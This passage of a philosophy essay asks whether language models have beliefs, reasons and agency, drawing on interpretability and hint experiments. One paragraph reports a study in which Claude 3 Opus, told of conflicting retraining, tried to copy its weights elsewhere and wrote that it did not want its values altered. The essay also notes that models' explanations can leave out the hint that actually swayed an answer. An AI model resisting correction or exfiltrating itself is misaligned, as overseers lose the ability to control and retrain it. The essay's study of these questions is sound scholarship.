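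Coherence is hard to establish. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested other researchers' method for telling from a model's activity whether it took a sentence to be true. The method was right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had apparently picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, since a model seemed to mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

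Editing experiments likewise suggest partial integration. Chalmers discusses one in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could normally draw both conclusions.

The last-digit feature is a poor candidate for a belief by these standards because it tracks a property of two numbers and does not mark a sentence as true or false. It can still have content, as Stich's subdoxastic states do.

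### Learning, agency and aims

Dretske held that a state represents a condition when learning links it to an output because it indicates that condition. Butlin shows that AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, meets this requirement. During training, a program compared each of the network's answers with the correct label and adjusted the network. If a pattern of activity occurred with pictures of pandas, training tended to preserve its link with the output "panda" for that reason. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 presumably acquired its effect on sums in a similar way.

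For Dretske, a classifier's outputs would then be actions. Butlin regards this as a problem for the theory, because AlexNet does not pursue a goal. He adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, so that the system comes to produce an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer to one picture had no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards and its outputs affect its later inputs, makes it possible. One common method estimates the total reward, *Q*, that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate in proportion to

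*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a position from which the next move is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the first move's estimated value is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system then raises that estimate and comes to favour the first move because it leads to the second.

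Butlin concludes that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. Their predictions in training do not affect which words come next, so they cannot learn to use predictions to influence later words. Looking ahead to later words would not make them agents either, if they did so only to predict better. So the fact that Claude prepares the word "rabbit" for the end of a line is not enough to make it an agent.

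But developers now also reward models for reaching correct answers after long chains of thought. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of its input, and training can reinforce a sentence because it leads to a rewarded answer. That seems to satisfy Butlin's condition, although his 2022 verdict was about models without such training.

An agent of this minimal kind need not act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that we may reasonably say that a reinforcement learner acts for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search forward through the consequences of its actions. A language model that writes "moving left would hit the wall" and then moves right looks like such a system, but it qualifies only if the written forecast affects the move, and the maze experiments gave mixed evidence that it does.

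In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) claims that current reasoning models that value self-preservation and are weakly reasons-responsive are "emergent agents". Philosophers generally call a system weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least some situations, having a good reason to act differently would lead it to do so. Part of her evidence is an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who told Claude 3 Opus about new training that conflicted with its existing values. In one setting, it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the network, to another location in 35 to 80 per cent of cases. Without information about the new training, it did so in 0.5 per cent of cases.

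Sekatskaya also quotes private notes in which the model wrote that it did not want its values altered. These notes are as open to doubt as any other chain of thought. The difference in rates is better evidence, because the behaviour depended on information that would matter to a system protecting its values. But the model might have been reproducing a familiar kind of story about machines that escape. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary whether copying the weights would protect the model's values, and see whether its attempts varied accordingly.

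### Can a system that predicts words reason?

Evans required that a state serve as input to a reasoning system. If language models do not reason, no state inside one meets his condition, however many tasks it affects. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that they do not reason. He says people usually define reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, whereas a model only assigns probabilities to continuations of a text. Training makes these probabilities match those in a body of writing. When a model's output is logical, according to Højer, the model is reproducing regularities in that writing, and its training does not guarantee that its output will always be logical.

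Højer suggests measuring how closely a model approximates logical consistency, using κ(*y* | *x*), the probability that it continues text *x* with *y*. If *t*(*x*) rewords *x* without changing its logic, the distance between the sets of continuation probabilities for *x* and *t*(*x*) should be at most a small number ε. If *y* follows from *x* by a logical rule, κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small. Models often fail such tests. Højer also cites a finding that chains of thought with meaningless steps can improve performance on some tasks, so we shouldn't assume that every written step is a premise.

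Still, people violate such standards too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Højer cites on this kind of invariance, showed that rewording a choice can change what people decide. Also, describing a model as a mapping from texts to probabilities does not specify how the network computes the mapping. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point against the argument that models know nothing because they only predict sequences. They reply that a system may track truth as a means to something else, as humans do even though natural selection favoured reproduction.

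When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", its answer changed to fit the ant. The replaced state affected the answer much as a premise would, which is evidence of reasoning in a modest sense, even if the model is often inconsistent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute with Højer is partly about how logically consistent a system must be to count as reasoning.

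Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that a model's outputs are "guided by reasons". He holds that a probabilistic mapping fully characterises how the model works, and that drawing one output at random is not a choice. He is right about the random draw. If a model gives answer C a probability of 0.6, chance explains why it outputs C on one run and A on another. But a hint may have raised that probability from 0.2, and we can still ask whether the hint did so as a reason.

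Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to have commitments of its own. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, agrees that commitments to norms matter but argues that an AI system could have them, and that researchers could test for this. We can't tell from either view whether a model has reasons, because an agent can have reasons without being responsible for its inferences, as Smithies's toddler does.

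### The sum

Evans's condition has two parts, and a state can meet one without the other. The first part requires that what the subject thinks and plans depend systematically on the information. Claude's state for "France" partly met this requirement, because replacing that state changed several different kinds of answer. Whether the model reports the state doesn't matter here. A feature that affects only one narrow pathway fails the requirement. The feature for 6 and 9 seems to fail for this reason, because all its known uses help the model add.

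A further experiment could test whether the model uses this information more widely. Researchers could ask whether 36 + 59 is odd, without asking for the sum, and replace the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 6 and 8. If the model then said that the sum was even, it would be using the information for at least one project besides stating totals. Evans's condition also requires the information to feed a system that applies concepts. To show this, researchers would need separate evidence that the model can freely recombine what it represents, as the Generality Constraint requires.

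Stich would probably classify the feature as subdoxastic and say it has the ordinary content that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. McDowell would regard it as part of what makes adding possible and say it has content only in an "as if" sense. Peacocke's account of how an experience makes a judgement rational requires the experience to be conscious, and these experiments provide no evidence of consciousness.

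Hurley allows reasons that an agent can use in only one context, so on her view narrow use would not rule out a reason. She asks whether the state's effect depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, and the model's use of sums as intermediate steps suggests that it does. But if the model has any reason for answering "95", the most natural candidate is that 36 and 59 add up to 95. The feature helps the model register that fact, so an explanation of the model's reasons can leave the feature out, just as an explanation of a person's reasons can leave out cells in the visual cortex.

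On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the model has a reason for its answer only if the answer serves an intrinsic desire, which they think requires a working reward system. Developers reward models during training, but the network can answer users later without receiving any reward. The model could then have a reason only if training had produced something that works like a desire.

### Evidence or a push

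Whether the hint is a reason is harder to settle. A professor's opinion can be good evidence, so a model may switch to C because it treats the opinion as evidence that C is correct. Or the letter C in the prompt may make the model more likely to write C.

Suppose that without a hint the model gives A a probability of 0.5, C 0.3, and B and D 0.1 each. A professor then says he favours C. If he picks the right option with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the probability of C should become

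0.3*r* / (0.3*r* + 0.7(1 − *r*)/3)

When *r* is 0.8, the probability of C is about 0.84, so the model should switch to C. When *r* is 0.25, the professor does no better than chance, so the probability should stay at 0.3. When *r* is 0.1, his support is evidence against C, so the probability should fall to 0.125.

Researchers could state the professor's record in the prompt and vary it. If the model treats his opinion as evidence, the probability of C should rise a lot when he is usually right, stay about the same when he does no better than chance, and fall when he does worse than chance. If it rises equally in all three conditions, the hint merely shifts the output. The direction of change matters more than the exact figures, because the probability of an answer may not match the model's confidence in it. The researchers should also check that the model can use the record, for example by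 asking it to predict how often the professor will be right. They could use Højer's measure of distance to score the second condition, where the probabilities should barely change.

Another test is to ask the model for a *wrong* option. A model that takes the hint as evidence that C is correct should then avoid C, whereas a model that the hint merely pushes towards the letter would still favour it.

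An intervention inside the network could confirm the result. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate their requirement of use with a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers could push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, it was using that state as a belief. In the hint case, researchers could find the state that marks "C is the right answer" as true or false, and hold it at the value it had without the hint. If the answer still moved to C, the hint would be bypassing the model's estimate of what is true. However, it is difficult to find a state that reliably marks truth.

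A hint may have both effects. The probability the model gives C might rise to 0.9 when the professor is reliable and to 0.5 when he is guessing. The model would then be using his record while also leaning towards any option he named. None of these tests depends on whether the model's explanation mentions the professor.

On Dretske's account, the content of the model's internal state depends on why training led the model to follow experts' opinions. If the options that experts favoured in the training data were usually correct, the model may have learned to follow their opinions because they indicated correct answers. If human raters rewarded agreement, it may have done so because those opinions indicated what would win approval. The state behind the switch to C would have a different content in each case. In the experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers, the hint indicated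 which answer would earn a reward, not which was right.

The table sets out what each account implies. "Butlin" marks the row with a published precedent.

| Account | Unreported addition features | Unmentioned hint | Fact on which the verdict depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Have content if they usefully guide output, but do not meet his condition if used only to add | Meets part of the condition if many inferences depend on it | How many tasks change when researchers alter the state, and whether the model has recombinable concepts |
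| Stich | Subdoxastic | Belief-like if it combines with other information about the professor | How isolated the state is from inference |
| McDowell | Part of the machinery, with content "as if" | A reason only if the model can assess it as one | Whether its assessment of the hint changes its answer, and whether it is a subject at all |
| Peacocke | No reason for a judgement unless conscious | Outside his account of perception | Whether the model has conscious states |
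| Dretske (Butlin) | Have content that explains the answer | Represents whatever the hint indicated when the model learned to follow it | What happened in training |
| Hurley | Possibly a reason limited to one context | A reason if its effect suits the model's aim | What happens when the aim or the professor's record changes |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Not a reason without a desire that the answer serves | A reason if it makes the answer rational given such a desire, and causes it for that reason | Whether training leaves a state that works like a desire |

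Arpaly and Schroeder, Hurley and Dretske allow reasons that an agent cannot report. McDowell requires more, because he thinks a rational agent must be able to question its reasons. A model can write "But is the professor reliable?" We would have evidence that it was actually questioning its reasons if it changed its answer on finding the professor unreliable, and if altering the network's internal assessment of his reliability also changed the answer. McDowell could still deny that a language model is the kind of thing that has a point of view from which to ask.

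### Is the content borrowed?

One objection is that nothing in the network means anything except to us. Keshet holds that a model's apparent intentionality is derived, just as a printed sentence gets its meaning from the people who write and read it. On this view, researchers supply the meaning when they label a feature "Texas", and users supply it when they read "Austin" as the name of a city.

The researchers chose the label because of what activates the feature and what the feature does. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They could work out from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network made moves more appropriate to a white piece there. The activity guided the network's moves whether or not anybody had decoded it.

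Human purposes did play a part, because people chose the game and the training. Dretske thought this sort of dependence mattered. Butlin notes that Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. That claim is hard to accept for networks whose designers specify how they learn but not which features they will form. Butlin also finds it surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

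The objection is stronger for words that refer to things in the world. A model trained only on text has never seen Austin, so it is connected to the city through what people have written. Chalmers mentions the argument that models inherit meanings from the language they use. People do this too, since someone who has never seen an elm can ask whether elms grow in Spain. If meaning is inherited, an interpreter doesn't have to supply the content each time, but a theory of the model's content has to take into account the human community as well as the network.

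### Whose reasons would they be?

Even if there is a reason, it may be unclear whether it belongs to the network or to a character the network is playing. If a user asks a model to play a student who trusts all professors, it may write, "I chose C because Professor Lee said so." That gives the character a reason, as a line in a novel might, but that reason may not be what led the network to produce C.

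Researchers could keep the question and the hint the same and change the character the model plays. If the hint shifted the answer just as much when the model played a student who distrusts professors, the hint's influence would not depend on the character. If the influence disappeared, the network's use of the hint would depend on the character. The network would still be producing the answer, but we could not explain the answer without mentioning the character.

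Components raise the opposite problem. The feature for 6 and 9 belongs to a small part of the network, and Evans would not credit the whole subject with information that only a part can use. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does attribute knowledge to a part. His example is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. People could ask infinitely many arithmetic questions, so a finite book must contain general procedures and not just a list of answers. Choi concludes that the knowledge belongs to the rulebook, not to the room as a whole.

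That may be a useful way to locate an ability, but only something that acts can have reasons for acting, and a book on a shelf does not act. Butlin likewise takes the candidates for agency to be particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. When a language model reasons in writing, the best candidate is the running network together with the text it has produced so far, because the network has to combine the question, the hint and its own earlier sentences to reach an answer. It doesn't follow that every state in the network is a reason the whole system has, just as not every state in D.F.'s brain was a reason she had.

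### Justifications and mechanisms

A defender of the models could say that their explanations aren't meant to describe mechanisms. Someone who justifies "95" by adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1 has shown that the answer is correct. Chalmers thinks that one event can have several good explanations, and he argues that an account of a system's attitudes can explain why it did something even if it leaves out the algorithm. On this view, a justification may omit neurons and pathways, which belong in a mechanism log.

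This works for the sum if the model is only justifying its answer. But the researchers asked how it had got the answer, and its reply described a process. An account of a process can leave out detail and still be true, so we need a way to distinguish a simplified description from a wrong one. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network has the same effects as making the matching changes in the algorithm:

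τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω(ᵢ))

Here *L*ᵢ is the network after a change *i*, and *H*ω(ᵢ) is the algorithm after the matching change. "Run" gives the result of running each, and τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's states.

Suppose that while the network adds 36 + 59, researchers replace what it computes from the last digits with what it computes from the last digits of 31 + 52. By the school method, the last digits now give 3 with nothing to carry, so the answer should become 83. On the two-pathway account, the network should produce the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93. Because the two descriptions predict different answers, carrying is not just a less detailed description of the same process.

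Some philosophers doubt that models' explanations are justifications in the full sense either. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds, and therefore cannot perform speech acts such as assertion. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments that one must defend, repair or withdraw when challenged. If models do not do this, their explanations may not count as giving reasons. Models might still have reasons for their answers, since on Hurley's account a rat may press a lever for a reason even though it gives no justifications.

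In the hint case, even an explanation that ignores mechanisms can omit something it should include. Suppose the model's explanation for choosing C is that plants need light, but it would have chosen A without the professor's opinion. The point about plants may justify C. But if the model used the opinion as evidence, the explanation omits a premise on which the answer depended, and a full statement of the model's reasons would include it. If the opinion influenced the choice without serving as evidence, the model may have had no reason to choose C over A, and a faithful explanation would have to cite the opinion as a cause.
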